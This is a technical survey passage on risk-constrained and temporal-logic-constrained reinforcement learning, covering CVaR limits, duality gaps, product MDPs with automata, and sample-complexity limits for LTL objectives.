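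If the agent only has to minimise CVaR, dynamic programming can replace the linear programs. The agent then needs to remember its remaining budget, which is $\eta$ minus the cost so far. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) builds on Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 result that some deterministic policy using only the state, the time and the remaining budget is optimal among all history-dependent policies. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) accordingly frames the learning problem as finding the best pair of policy and starting budget. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) computes the values for all budgets on a grid in a single run, then scans over starting budgets. In its test with a robot crossing cratered terrain, the version that learns from experience converged after about 50,000 training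 iterations.

Carpin and colleagues also deal with missions of random length, whose total cost has no upper limit. They stop every run after $T$ steps. Suppose there are $n$ states, no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, and every policy finishes within $n$ steps with probability at least $p$, wherever it starts. Stopping early then lowers the optimal CVaR by at most

$$\frac{n\,c_{\max}}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-p)^{\lfloor(T+1)/n\rfloor}}{p}.$$

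The factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ appears because the long runs that truncation cuts short may all belong to the tail. With ten states, $c_{\max}=1$, $p=1/2$ and $\alpha=0.95$, keeping the error below 0.1 requires 119 steps. Rounding the running cost to a grid, with a further error of 0.1, requires about 142,000 grid values. The ten states therefore become about 170 million combinations of state, running cost and step.

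In one experiment, a robot had to reach a goal by time 15 and could move faster at a higher risk of getting stuck for a while. The policy with the lowest expected time took 15 or longer in 61 of 1,000 runs. The policy with the lowest CVaR at the 95% level did so in fewer than 30 of 1,000 runs, but its average time was higher.

### Two acceptable policies, one unacceptable mixture

State augmentation turned a limit on the probability of failure into a linear constraint, but with a limit on CVaR the resulting constraint is not even convex. With the worst half of runs as the tail again, a sure cost of 1 has a CVaR of 1, and so does a cost of 2 that occurs with probability 1/4 and is otherwise 0. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the total is 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The worst half then contains all the runs that cost 2 and three quarters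 of those that cost 1, so the CVaR is 1.25. A limit of 1 therefore allows both policies but excludes their mixture, which a convex constraint would also allow.

A policy meets the limit if the inequality holds for some $\eta$. The sure cost meets it with $\eta=1$ and the gamble with $\eta=0$, but no value of $\eta$ works for their mixture, so the mixture violates the limit. For each $\eta$, the acceptable enlarged occupancy measures form a polytope, so scanning over $\eta$ searches a union of polytopes.

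This undermines the usual duality argument. In the example with a limit of 1.5, the relaxed problem is to maximise expected reward minus $\lambda(\mathrm{CVaR}-1.5)$, where $\lambda$ is a multiplier. Taking no risks scores $1.5\lambda$, always taking exactly one scores $1+0.5\lambda$, and always taking two scores $2-0.5\lambda$. For any $\lambda$, at least one of these scores is 1.5 or more, but the best policy within the limit earns 1.25. There is therefore a duality gap of 0.25, even though the Slater condition holds by a wide margin.

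An algorithm that adjusts $\lambda$ in small steps ends up near $\lambda=1$ and switches between taking no risks and taking two, choosing two about three quarters of the time. The average of the CVaRs is 1.5, as required. But a policy that takes two risks in three quarters of its runs has a CVaR of 2, the worst possible value. Expected costs don't have this problem, because the expected cost of a mixture of policies is the average of their expected costs.

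*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the gap by keeping $\eta$ outside the duality argument. For a fixed $\eta$ the constraint is linear, so strong duality holds under the Slater condition, and a separate search looks for the best $\eta$. The Slater condition must hold for all $\eta$ around the best one. The constraints apply to the cost of single steps. Lee and colleagues remark that earlier work on multiplier methods for the CVaR of total cost had not shown any meaningful relation to the original problem.

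They leave open whether full strong duality, with $\eta$ inside the argument, always holds. It fails, for example, when one state has three actions that earn and cost 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and the CVaR of a single step is limited to 1.5. The calculation and the gap are the same as above. A CVaR limit can therefore be nonconvex even when it is a function of the occupancy measure.

A designer who wants convexity back can require the inequality for every $\eta$ instead of for some $\eta$. Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, do this by choosing a benchmark $Y$, a random cost that the designer would accept. In terms of costs, they require

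$$\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^+]\le\mathbb{E}[(Y-\eta)^+]\quad\text{for all }\eta.$$

Every risk-averse decision-maker then finds $C$ at least as good as $Y$, and the CVaR of $C$ is no higher than that of $Y$ at any level. If $Y$ takes finitely many values, one linear inequality per value is enough. The multipliers on these inequalities together form a utility function that the agent adds to its reward.

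Haskell and Jain apply these constraints to single steps. In the discounted case they say they are interested in the distribution of the discounted total, but their constraint sums the shortfalls of separate steps, so it cannot distinguish A, B and C. If the state includes the running cost, the same inequalities can restrict the total. The best reward in the example is again 1.25 if the benchmark costs 1 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. However, the designer now has to specify a whole distribution, and a benchmark that does not fit the problem can rule out good policies that a single CVaR limit would allow.

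### Carrying a risk level instead

A running cost has no natural range, and its grid can be huge. Many researchers therefore tried a memory that always lies between 0 and 1. The idea is easiest to explain for rewards, where the worst runs are those that earn least. Let $W_u$ be the mean reward of the worst fraction $u$ of runs. These runs include some fraction $u_{s'}$ of the runs through each next state $s'$, so for a given policy

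$$W_u=\min\Big\{\frac1u\sum_{s'}P(s')\,u_{s'}\,W_{u_{s'}}(s')\ :\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,u_{s'}=u,\ \ 0\le u_{s'}\le1\Big\}.$$

Here $W_{u}(s')$ is the mean of the worst fraction $u$ of runs from $s'$ on. An agent could track its current risk level $u$ instead of its running cost. This is called the dual approach because it comes from the dual form of CVaR, which is a minimum over reweighted probabilities. Tracking the running cost is called the primal approach.

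The formula correctly evaluates a given policy. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow and others used it to search for an optimal policy by adding a maximum over actions in each next state. They claimed that this recursion finds the optimal policy if the grid is fine enough, and a single run seemed to give the optimal policies for all risk levels. Several later algorithms relied on this claim, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

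Hau and colleagues disproved it with a small example. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 earns 10. In state 1, the agent can earn 0 for certain or take a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The aim is to maximise the mean of the worst half of runs.

If the agent plays safe, the worst half of runs are those through state 1, and their mean is 0. If it gambles, the worst half are the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10, and their mean is −14. Randomising does not help, so the true optimum is 0, whereas the recursion gives 4.

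The error comes from the order of the minimum and the maximum. The recursion finds the best action for each split $(u_1,u_2)$, then takes the minimum over splits. If all runs through state 1 count as bad, so that $u_1=1$ and $u_2=0$, the recursion uses the gamble, because its overall mean is 40. The minimum is at $u_1=0.6$ and $u_2=0.4$, where both actions give 4. But an agent takes only one action in state 1. If it plays safe, the worst half is the split with $u_1=1$, and the agent cannot switch to the gamble in response. A finer grid does not remove the error. Because the actions tie at the minimum, the recursion could also choose the gamble, whose true value is −14.

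Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain when such errors occur. Take a policy that chooses its action by the risk level it carries, and attach a risk level to every possible history. The levels have to satisfy three conditions:

- they must single out the runs that really are the worst,
- they must average correctly over next states, and
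- the policy, given these levels, must take the actions that lead to those runs.

The recursion's value for the policy is correct exactly when some assignment of levels meets all three, and is otherwise too high. In the worked example, the recursion's policy chooses the safe action only at risk levels up to 0.5. But when it does, all runs through that state belong to the worst half, which requires a level of 1 there. For a safety application, overestimating the value is worse than underestimating it.

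They also show that no deterministic policy based on the state and the risk level can be optimal for all starting levels. In an example with three actions, the starting levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in the same state, but the optimal action there is different for each. They recommend training a policy for one risk level at a time, as they say the primal approach does. But the primal approach can use one table of solutions for all $\eta$ to cover every risk level, changing only the starting budget, because its inner problem, minimising $\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^+]$, does not contain $\alpha$.

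Carrying a risk level does work for VaR. Suppose the agent wants to earn at least $z$ in all but a fraction $u$ of its runs. It can divide this allowance among the next states in any way that averages to $u$, and VaR is the highest $z$ it can secure. Choosing the division and choosing the actions are both maximisations, so their order does not matter. In the gamble example, an agent with an allowance of 20% can assign it all to state 1, where it becomes 40%. This is just enough to cover the gamble's losses, so the agent earns at least 10 in 80% of its runs.

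Hau and colleagues prove this after correcting details in an earlier version, where two definitions of a quantile were confused. The two definitions can give very different values. Under policy A, half of the runs have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 2, so the median cost is 0 by one definition and 2 by the other.

### Risk measured one step at a time

CVaR of the total cost is a static risk measure: it looks at the whole run from the start. A nested risk measure applies CVaR again at every step to the cost still to come:

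$$V_t(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V_{t+1}(S')\big)\Big\}.$$

This needs no memory and no scan. It is equivalent to minimising the expected cost under the worst transition probabilities, where each probability can increase by a factor of up to $1/(1-\alpha)$ at every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives the corresponding recursion on the original states.

The nested CVaR can be far from the static CVaR. Suppose a fair coin decides at each of 100 steps whether a cost of 1 occurs. The static CVaR at the 50% level is the average cost of the worst half of runs, about 54. The nested CVaR at the same level is 100, because it counts the worse outcome at every step.

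Nested CVaR also depends on when the agent gets information about the cost. In the earlier example, the cost is 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If a single draw decides it, the nested CVaR at the 50% level is 1. If two coin tosses at successive steps decide it, with a cost only after two heads, the nested CVaR is 2, even though the total cost has the same distribution. As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out, almost all nested measures depend on timing in this way, which makes them awkward to estimate because a record of total costs is not enough.

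Nested CVaR can be lower than static CVaR, so a policy can meet a limit on the nested value and exceed the same limit on the static value. The coin toss between a sure cost of 1 and that gamble is an example. If the toss comes first and a single draw then decides the gamble, the CVaR after the toss is 1 either way, so the nested CVaR is 1. The static CVaR is 1.25.

### Variance

Variance has a formula of the same type as CVaR,

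$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=\min_y\ \mathbb{E}\big[(C-y)^2\big],$$

where the best $y$ is the mean. With the running total in the state, the designer can again scan over one number. Mixing causes the same trouble as before. Never taking a risk and always taking two both have a variance of 0, but policy A, a coin toss between them, has a variance of 1. This example also shows why a variance limit is of little use for safety without a limit on the mean, since an agent that always causes the greatest possible harm meets it.

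Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that maximising the mean reward under a variance limit is NP-hard in some cases and strongly NP-hard in others. Strongly NP-hard problems stay hard even when all the numbers are small. The strongly hard cases presumably include agents that cannot use their running total, since the scan handles small whole numbers well. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reported that there was still no efficient approach for the total reward over a finite horizon.

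### Learning from rare outcomes

An agent that learns from experience has little data about the tail. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that only a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the observed runs carries information about CVaR. At the 99% level, only about ten of 1,000 runs are useful. The rule can be too pessimistic if costs are bounded. For example, when costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst 1% of runs have nearly the same cost, so a few of them are enough to estimate CVaR.

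For nested CVaR, *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) reports that the best known bound on the number of samples is of order

$$\frac{|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4(1-\alpha)^2},$$

up to logarithms. At the 95% level, the last factor alone multiplies the data by 400. The paper's own method covers a whole family of risk measures, but its bound for CVaR has $(1-\gamma)^6$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^4$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is 10,000 times as many samples.

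Lee and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that must navigate without breaking safety rules. Each step that breaks a rule incurs a cost of 1. They added random noise to all actions and trained for 5 to 10 million steps. The table gives averages over the last ten episodes and compares them with PPO, a standard algorithm, trained without any constraint.

| Task | Cost: unconstrained | Cost: CVaR limit | Reward: unconstrained | Reward: CVaR limit |
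|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The agents avoided all violations, but on the Button task they lost almost 90% of the reward. It is hard to say how much of this is due to CVaR. When a step has a cost of either 0 or 1 and violations are rarer than the tail fraction, the CVaR of a step is the frequency of violations divided by that fraction. On these tasks, a CVaR limit below 1 is therefore an ordinary expected-cost limit with a smaller threshold, and the table has no agent trained with such a limit for comparison. Ten episodes are also little evidence about a tail. If a quarter of all episodes had violations, ten episodes would still all be clean about 6% of the time.

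## Temporal-logic requirements

Suppose a robot that has visited a chemical store must wash before it enters the kitchen. Whether it may enter depends on where it has been and in what order, so no cost on single state-action pairs can express the rule. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. Its formulas combine statements about the current state, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators.

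| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf X\,a$ | $a$ holds at the next step |
| $\mathsf F\,a$ | $a$ holds eventually |
| $\mathsf G\,a$ | $a$ always holds |
| $a\,\mathsf U\,b$ | $a$ holds until $b$ does, and $b$ does hold at some point |

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write three standard control tasks this way. Balancing a pole is $\mathsf G\,\text{up}$, driving a car up a hill is $\mathsf F\,\text{goal}$, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is $\mathsf F\,\mathsf G\,\text{up}$. The washing rule is

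$$\mathsf G\big(\text{store}\to(\neg\text{kitchen}\ \mathsf W\ \text{wash})\big),$$

where $\mathsf W$ is like $\mathsf U$ except that the robot never has to wash if it stays out of the kitchen forever.

Each infinite trajectory either satisfies or violates a given linear temporal logic (LTL) formula, so a designer can require the formula to hold with probability one or some lower probability. Because LTL describes one trajectory at a time, rules about what the agent could still do need a branching-time logic.

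Formulas differ in what an observer can conclude from the first part of a trajectory. Yang and colleagues use Manna and Pnueli's 1987 classification, which includes the following classes.

| Class | Example | What a finite part of the trajectory can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | "Safe for the next 100 steps" | Everything, by a fixed deadline |
| Safety | "Never enter the pit", "no kitchen before washing" | Violation only |
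| Guarantee, or co-safe | "Eventually reach the exit" | Satisfaction only |
| Recurrence | "Return to the charger again and again", $\mathsf G\,\mathsf F\,\text{charger}$ | Neither |
| Persistence | "Eventually stay upright for good", $\mathsf F\,\mathsf G\,\text{up}$ | Neither |

### The washing rule and the occupancy measure

The robot starts in a hall that leads to the store, the washroom and the kitchen, and it returns to the hall after each visit. It follows the rule if it visits the store, then the washroom, then the kitchen, but breaks it if it visits the washroom before the store and then goes to the kitchen. Both routes include one visit to each of the three rooms, so their total visit counts are the same.

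The time-indexed occupancy measure distinguishes these two robots, but it can fail to distinguish robots that choose at random. Suppose a careful robot makes two trips. It first goes to the store or the washroom, each with probability 1/2. From the store it then goes to the washroom, and from the washroom it goes to the kitchen. A careless robot makes the same random first choice, but goes from the store to the kitchen and from the washroom to the washroom again. Both robots therefore make their second trip to the washroom or the kitchen with probability 1/2 each, so their time-indexed occupancy measures are equal. However, the careful robot never breaks the rule, while the careless one breaks it in half of its runs.

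Long-run averages contain even less information. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit has a long-run frequency of zero, so a car that stops once has the same long-run occupancy as a car that never stops. The paper concludes that, for this task, no reward on single transitions ensures that only correct policies maximise the long-run average reward.

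### Building the product MDP

We can restore linearity by using an automaton as the memory. For the washing rule, the automaton needs three states, and it changes state according to the room the robot enters.

| Automaton state | Hall | Store | Washroom | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Violated |
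| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The product MDP pairs each state $s$ of the environment with a state $q$ of the automaton. It is the enlarged MDP of the augmentation theorem, with $q$ as the memory and the table as the update rule. Four rooms and three automaton states give 12 pairs, but three of them, such as "in the store and clean", can never occur. Nothing after a violation can undo it, so we can also merge the four violated pairs into one, which leaves six states.

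The occupancy measure of the product now distinguishes the two robots. At the second trip, it has these entries for the hall:

| Automaton state and next room | Careful robot | Careless robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, washroom | 0 | 1/2 |
| Clean, kitchen | 1/2 | 0 |
| Contaminated, washroom | 1/2 | 0 |
| Contaminated, kitchen | 0 | 1/2 |

As with the failure flag, the probability of breaking the rule is now linear in the occupancy measure. If the rule must hold with probability one, the designer removes the choice "contaminated, kitchen". If some violations are acceptable, the designer adds one constraint to the linear program.

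A solution tells the robot what to do in each pair $(s,q)$. To use it in the original environment, the robot runs the automaton alongside and applies

$$\pi(a\mid h_t)=\pi^\times(a\mid s_t,q_t).$$

A memoryless policy on the product becomes a finite-memory policy on the original MDP, with the automaton serving as the memory (*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, 2025). Finite memory is enough for LTL objectives in general (*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, 2025). The robot here only has to remember whether it is contaminated.

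Without the bit that records contamination, a stationary policy that keeps visiting both the store and the kitchen eventually breaks the rule with probability one. A robot with a clock can follow a fixed rotation of store, washroom and kitchen, but if the washroom door sticks one time in ten, it enters the kitchen contaminated in a tenth of rounds. A robot that stores the bit can try the door again when it is still contaminated.

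### Two formulas at once

In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (2026) maximise the probability of one co-safe formula while keeping the probability of another above a threshold $\tau$. Their product contains one automaton for each formula, so it has $|S||Q_1||Q_2|$ states.

Neither probability involves discounting, and what the agent does after satisfying one formula still affects its chance of satisfying the other. Xuan and Wang therefore split each run when the agent first satisfies either formula. From then on, the agent can follow the policy most likely to satisfy the remaining formula. The linear program only has to cover the time before the split. It assigns each way of satisfying the first formula the highest probability of then satisfying the other.

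In one test, a robot on a grid of 20 cells should visit A and then B, and must also reach C with probability at least $\tau$. The two automata have three and two states, which gives 120 combinations of cell and automaton states. No policy reaches C with probability above 0.64. The constraint has no effect up to about $\tau=0.21$, and beyond that the robot randomises in a single cell. Each linear program took about two milliseconds to solve.

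The benefit of memory depends on the task. Xuan and Wang motivate their method with an example in which an agent should reach two targets. One action ends the run at the first target. Another reaches the second target with probability 0.1 and then returns the agent to its starting state. Only an agent that remembers whether it has reached the second target can reach both with certainty, but a stationary policy that picks the first action with probability 0.001 still reaches both in 99% of runs. Memory matters far more under the washing rule, because a stationary robot has to give up one of the rooms or break the rule.

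### Properties that only an infinite trajectory can settle

Recurrence requirements, such as visiting a charger infinitely often, also cannot be expressed as functions of the occupancy measure. Suppose policies A (repeat) and B (toss again) from the two-step example run forever, and one of the two actions is a visit to the charger. Both policies visit the charger with probability 1/2 at every step, so they have the same occupancy measure. But B visits it infinitely often with probability 1, while A does so with probability only 1/2.

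For such a property, a Büchi automaton accepts a trajectory if it passes through accepting states infinitely often, so no single state of a product MDP can mark success. To find the probability of acceptance, we need the end components of the product. An end component is a set of states with some actions for each state. These actions never lead out of the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other.

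The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting state. This is because, with probability one, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component, and an agent inside an end component can visit all of its states infinitely often by picking uniformly at random among the component's actions.

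For example, suppose a rover has a 0.9 probability of reaching a plateau with a charger, and otherwise enters a canyon with no charger and no way out. The plateau and the canyon are both end components, but only the plateau is accepting. The rover can therefore satisfy $\mathsf G\,\mathsf F\,\text{charger}$ with probability 0.9.

A rover that stays on the plateau forever visits it infinitely often, so the undiscounted occupancy measure is infinite there. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, avoid this by collapsing each maximal end component $C$ into one state with an extra action, "stay", which ends the run. The occupancy of "stay" is the probability of remaining in $C$ forever, so

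$$\Pr{}^\pi(\text{formula holds})=\sum_{C\text{ accepting}}\tilde d(C,\text{stay}),$$

which is linear in the occupancy measure of the collapsed product.

Wagner and colleagues also let the designer require a minimum probability for a second recurrence property. An optimal policy can then choose at random, once at the start, between two stationary policies that may themselves randomise. With one extra bit of memory, the two policies can be deterministic. The bit matters if the agent has to alternate between two places from a single hub, which a deterministic stationary policy cannot do.

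Plain recurrence is a weak safety requirement. A rover that returns to its charger after 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000 and so on satisfies the formula, although its battery would soon be flat. The rule "return within 50 steps of the last visit" is safer, and a finite part of the trajectory can violate it. Its automaton is a counter with about 50 states.

### How large the automaton can be

In the worst case, the number of states of a deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A state may have to store which parts of the formula the rest of the run still has to fulfil, and there are exponentially many combinations of parts. Several combinations can be possible at once, depending on how the run continues. A deterministic automaton cannot branch to follow each one separately, so a single state may have to store a whole set of combinations, which adds the second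 exponential.

The only nondeterministic choice in a limit-deterministic automaton for $\mathsf F\,\mathsf G\,\text{up}$ is when to make a single jump to a state that accepts only if the pendulum stays up from then on. In the product MDP, this jump becomes an extra action, so the agent chooses when to take it. In the worst case, the automaton's size is still doubly exponential in the length of the formula for full LTL, but it is only singly exponential for a large part of the language.

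Typical formulas are far from the worst case. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) describes a nursery robot that must check on a baby repeatedly, recharge after each undisturbed visit, notify an adult if it disturbs the baby, and stay out of a danger zone. The formula has six parts, and its limit-deterministic automaton has 57 states, so the product with a 20-cell grid has 1,140 states. But the number of states can grow quickly when a robot must follow several independent rules. A robot with ten independent washing rules, one for each of ten substances, has to track $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of clean and contaminated.

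### Discounted reward with an undiscounted property

Kalagarla and colleagues seek the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that satisfy an LTL formula with probability one. The reward is computed from the discounted occupancy measure of the product, $y$. But discounting gives late events little weight, while the first violation of the formula counts the same whenever it happens.

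The washing rule creates no conflict, because the designer can remove the forbidden choice and then maximise any reward. Recurrence is harder, because no single choice violates it. Kalagarla and colleagues add a goal state to a second copy of the product. Each time the agent makes an accepting transition, the run moves to the goal with a fixed probability $1-\zeta$. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the goal with probability one, while a run with only $k$ misses it with probability $\zeta^k$. The formula therefore holds with probability one exactly when the agent reaches the goal with probability one. This condition is a linear constraint on a second, undiscounted occupancy measure $x$.

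Both measures have to come from the same policy, which means that

$$x(s,a)\sum_{a'}y(s,a')=y(s,a)\sum_{a'}x(s,a')\quad\text{for all }s,a.$$

This condition multiplies unknowns by each other, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Kalagarla and colleagues replace the condition with a binary variable for each state and action. At most one variable per state can be 1, and if the variable for $(s,a)$ is 0, both $x(s,a)$ and $y(s,a)$ must be 0. In every state the agent visits, the two measures can then be positive only for the same single action, so the policy is deterministic.

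The binary variables make the running time unpredictable. The nursery problem on a 10-by-10 grid has 22,800 of them. The solver took 46 seconds when the reward at the baby's location was 10, but 85 minutes when it was 50.

Excluding randomized policies can also lose almost all the reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it works in the hall, earns nothing on the way to the charger and back, and must keep returning to the charger. The automaton only needs to track visits to the charger, so a deterministic policy on the product makes the same choice every time the robot is in the hall. Always working breaks the rule, so the robot must go to the charger every time, and it earns nothing. A robot that instead goes to the charger with probability 0.001 follows the rule with probability one. With $\gamma=0.9$ it earns 9.98, compared with 10 for working forever. The theorem of Kalagarla and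 colleagues still holds, because they define the problem as finding the best deterministic policy.

### Why finite data cannot give a guarantee

So far the transition probabilities were known. Yang and colleagues study an agent that has to learn them. They require that, in every environment, the agent finds a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with confidence $1-\delta$, after a number of samples polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $|S|$ and $|A|$. They prove that this is possible if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always decides whether it is satisfied.

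The proof uses two nearly identical MDPs. In both, an agent starts in state $g$ and must eventually reach state $h$. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to $h$ with probability $p$, action 2 leads to a dead end with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays in $g$. In the second MDP, the two actions are swapped. The agent can reach $h$ with certainty in either MDP if it knows which action to take.

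Until the agent has seen a transition out of $g$, its data look the same in both MDPs. Any policy's probabilities of reaching $h$ in the two MDPs add up to one, because an action that leads to $h$ in one leads to the dead end in the other. For $\varepsilon<1/2$, no policy is therefore good enough in both, and in at least one of the MDPs the agent picks a bad policy with probability at least 1/2. After $N$ samples, the chance of having seen no transition out of $g$ is at least $(1-p)^N$. The agent thus needs

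$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, this is about 2,300 samples for $p=0.001$ and 2.3 million for $p=10^{-6}$. The agent does not know $p$, and no finite number of samples is enough for every $p$.

This argument does not apply to discounted rewards, because rare transitions hardly affect them. Suppose reaching $h$ earns a reward of 1, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=10^{-6}$. The right action has a value of only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one lowers the expected return by at most that much. Without discounting, the loss is 1, because the wrong action lowers the probability of reaching $h$ from 1 to 0.

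Yang and colleagues extend the result to all other non-finitary formulas by showing that each has a repeating pattern of events. If the pattern continues forever, the formula holds, but after any number of repetitions later events can still violate it, or the other way round. They build this pattern into the waiting state $g$. The washing rule has such a pattern if it must hold forever. If it only has to hold for the first 1,000 steps, it is finitary, and a guarantee is possible.

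Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on the two-MDP example with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as $p$ fell.

### Assuming a lower bound on the probabilities

If the agent knows that no possible transition is rarer than some $p$, it can calculate how many samples are enough. Wagner and colleagues determine this number almost exactly for recurrence properties. For each state-action pair, an agent with a simulator needs on the order of

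$$\frac1p+\frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithms. Here $p$ only has to bound the transitions inside end components. $B$ is the longest expected time that any deterministic stationary policy takes to settle into the states it will visit forever. With $p=0.001$, $B=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two terms are 1,000 and 10,000. An earlier guarantee by Voloshin and others (2022), for problems without a second property, had $|S|^2B/\varepsilon^4$ as its second term, which is a million times larger for 100 states.

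The algorithm first records which transitions occur in the samples and uses them to identify the end components, without needing precise probabilities. It then collapses the end components and solves a reachability problem.

Yang and colleagues' example is hard because $B$ equals $1/p$ in it. Wagner and colleagues show that $1/p$ is unavoidable even when $B$ is small. In their example, the agent can choose an action that satisfies the property with probability 1/2, or enter a loop from which a transition of probability $\beta$ leads to the target and back. If $\beta$ is zero, the agent never reaches the target from the loop. If $\beta$ is positive, however small, the agent reaches it again and again with probability one. Every policy settles within two steps, but the agent still needs about $1/\beta$ samples to distinguish the two cases.

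### Translating the formula into rewards

Many algorithms replace the formula with a discounted reward on the product. A run that first reaches the target at step $k$ then earns $\gamma^k$ instead of 1, which can change the best choice. Suppose one route always reaches the target after 100 steps, while another reaches it at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise never. With $\gamma=0.99$, the reliable route has value $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ and the other has value 0.5, so the agent chooses the less reliable one. A discount factor above about 0.993 corrects this mistake, but the threshold depends on the environment, which is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Alur and others (2022) that no translation into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimality in all environments.

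Average rewards can express more requirements if they can depend on memory. For the petrol-station rule, a reward machine can track whether the car has made zero, one, or more than one stop, and give a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. The long-run average reward then equals the probability that the car stops exactly once. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that every LTL formula can be translated into a reward machine of this kind, even if the designer does not know the transition probabilities. It also gives an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with $\gamma$ approaching 1. The learned policies become optimal in the limit, but the algorithm cannot determine how close the current policy is to optimal.

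Palasamudram and colleagues get a stronger guarantee without rewards. Their algorithm works in stages. At stage $k$ it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least $1/2^k$, and it collects enough data for an error of at most $1/2^k$ with confidence $1-1/2^k$. Once $k is large enough, the assumption is true and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best deterministic policy and the next best. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm produces is exactly optimal.

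This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that stage. The worst-case bound on the gap is also tiny. With five states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, it is about $10^{-29}$, which corresponds to stage 97.

In tests on nine standard benchmarks, the median stage at which policies stopped improving was stage 2. On one benchmark, a model of philosophers competing for forks, the upper and lower bounds on the success probability only began to converge around stage 16. An agent can therefore have a good policy long before it can show that the policy is good. Some benchmarks are less informative than others, since on at least one the best achievable probability is zero and every policy is optimal.

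### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends these ideas to measured quantities and time limits, as in "whenever the temperature exceeds 80 degrees, it falls below 70 within ten seconds". If the agent acts once per second, a timer with about a dozen values is enough memory for this rule. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists algorithms published since 2016 for learning STL objectives and notes that many researchers use finite variants of LTL because the full language is hard to learn. Xuan and Wang note that work on planning with STL usually assumes deterministic dynamics, so its results do not apply to MDPs.

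STL also assigns each trajectory a margin, called its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For "the temperature always stays below 80", the margin is the smallest value of 80 minus the temperature during the run, so an agent that maximises the expected margin has to remember the smallest value so far. A policy with a higher average margin can still be more likely to violate the formula. A policy that stays 20 degrees below the limit in 90% of runs and exceeds it by 10 degrees in the rest has an average margin of 17, while one that always stays 5 degrees below has an average margin of 5.

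## Requirements about what the agent could still do

Suppose a robot drives from a yard into a shed and stays there. In one environment the shed door opens from the inside, while in another it locks behind the robot. The robot's trajectory and occupancy measure are the same in both, but it can return to the yard only in the first. The rule "always be able to return to the start" therefore depends on options that the robot may never use. LTL cannot express this rule because its formulas describe single runs.

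In a fixed environment, whether such a rule is a function of the occupancy measure depends on what "able" means. It can mean that some policy would bring the robot back, or that the robot's own policy would.

### Modal tasks

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what is possible and not only on what happens. They define a modal reward as a function $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,P)$ of the state, the action and all the transition probabilities. For example, an agent could get a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which it cannot reach the start.

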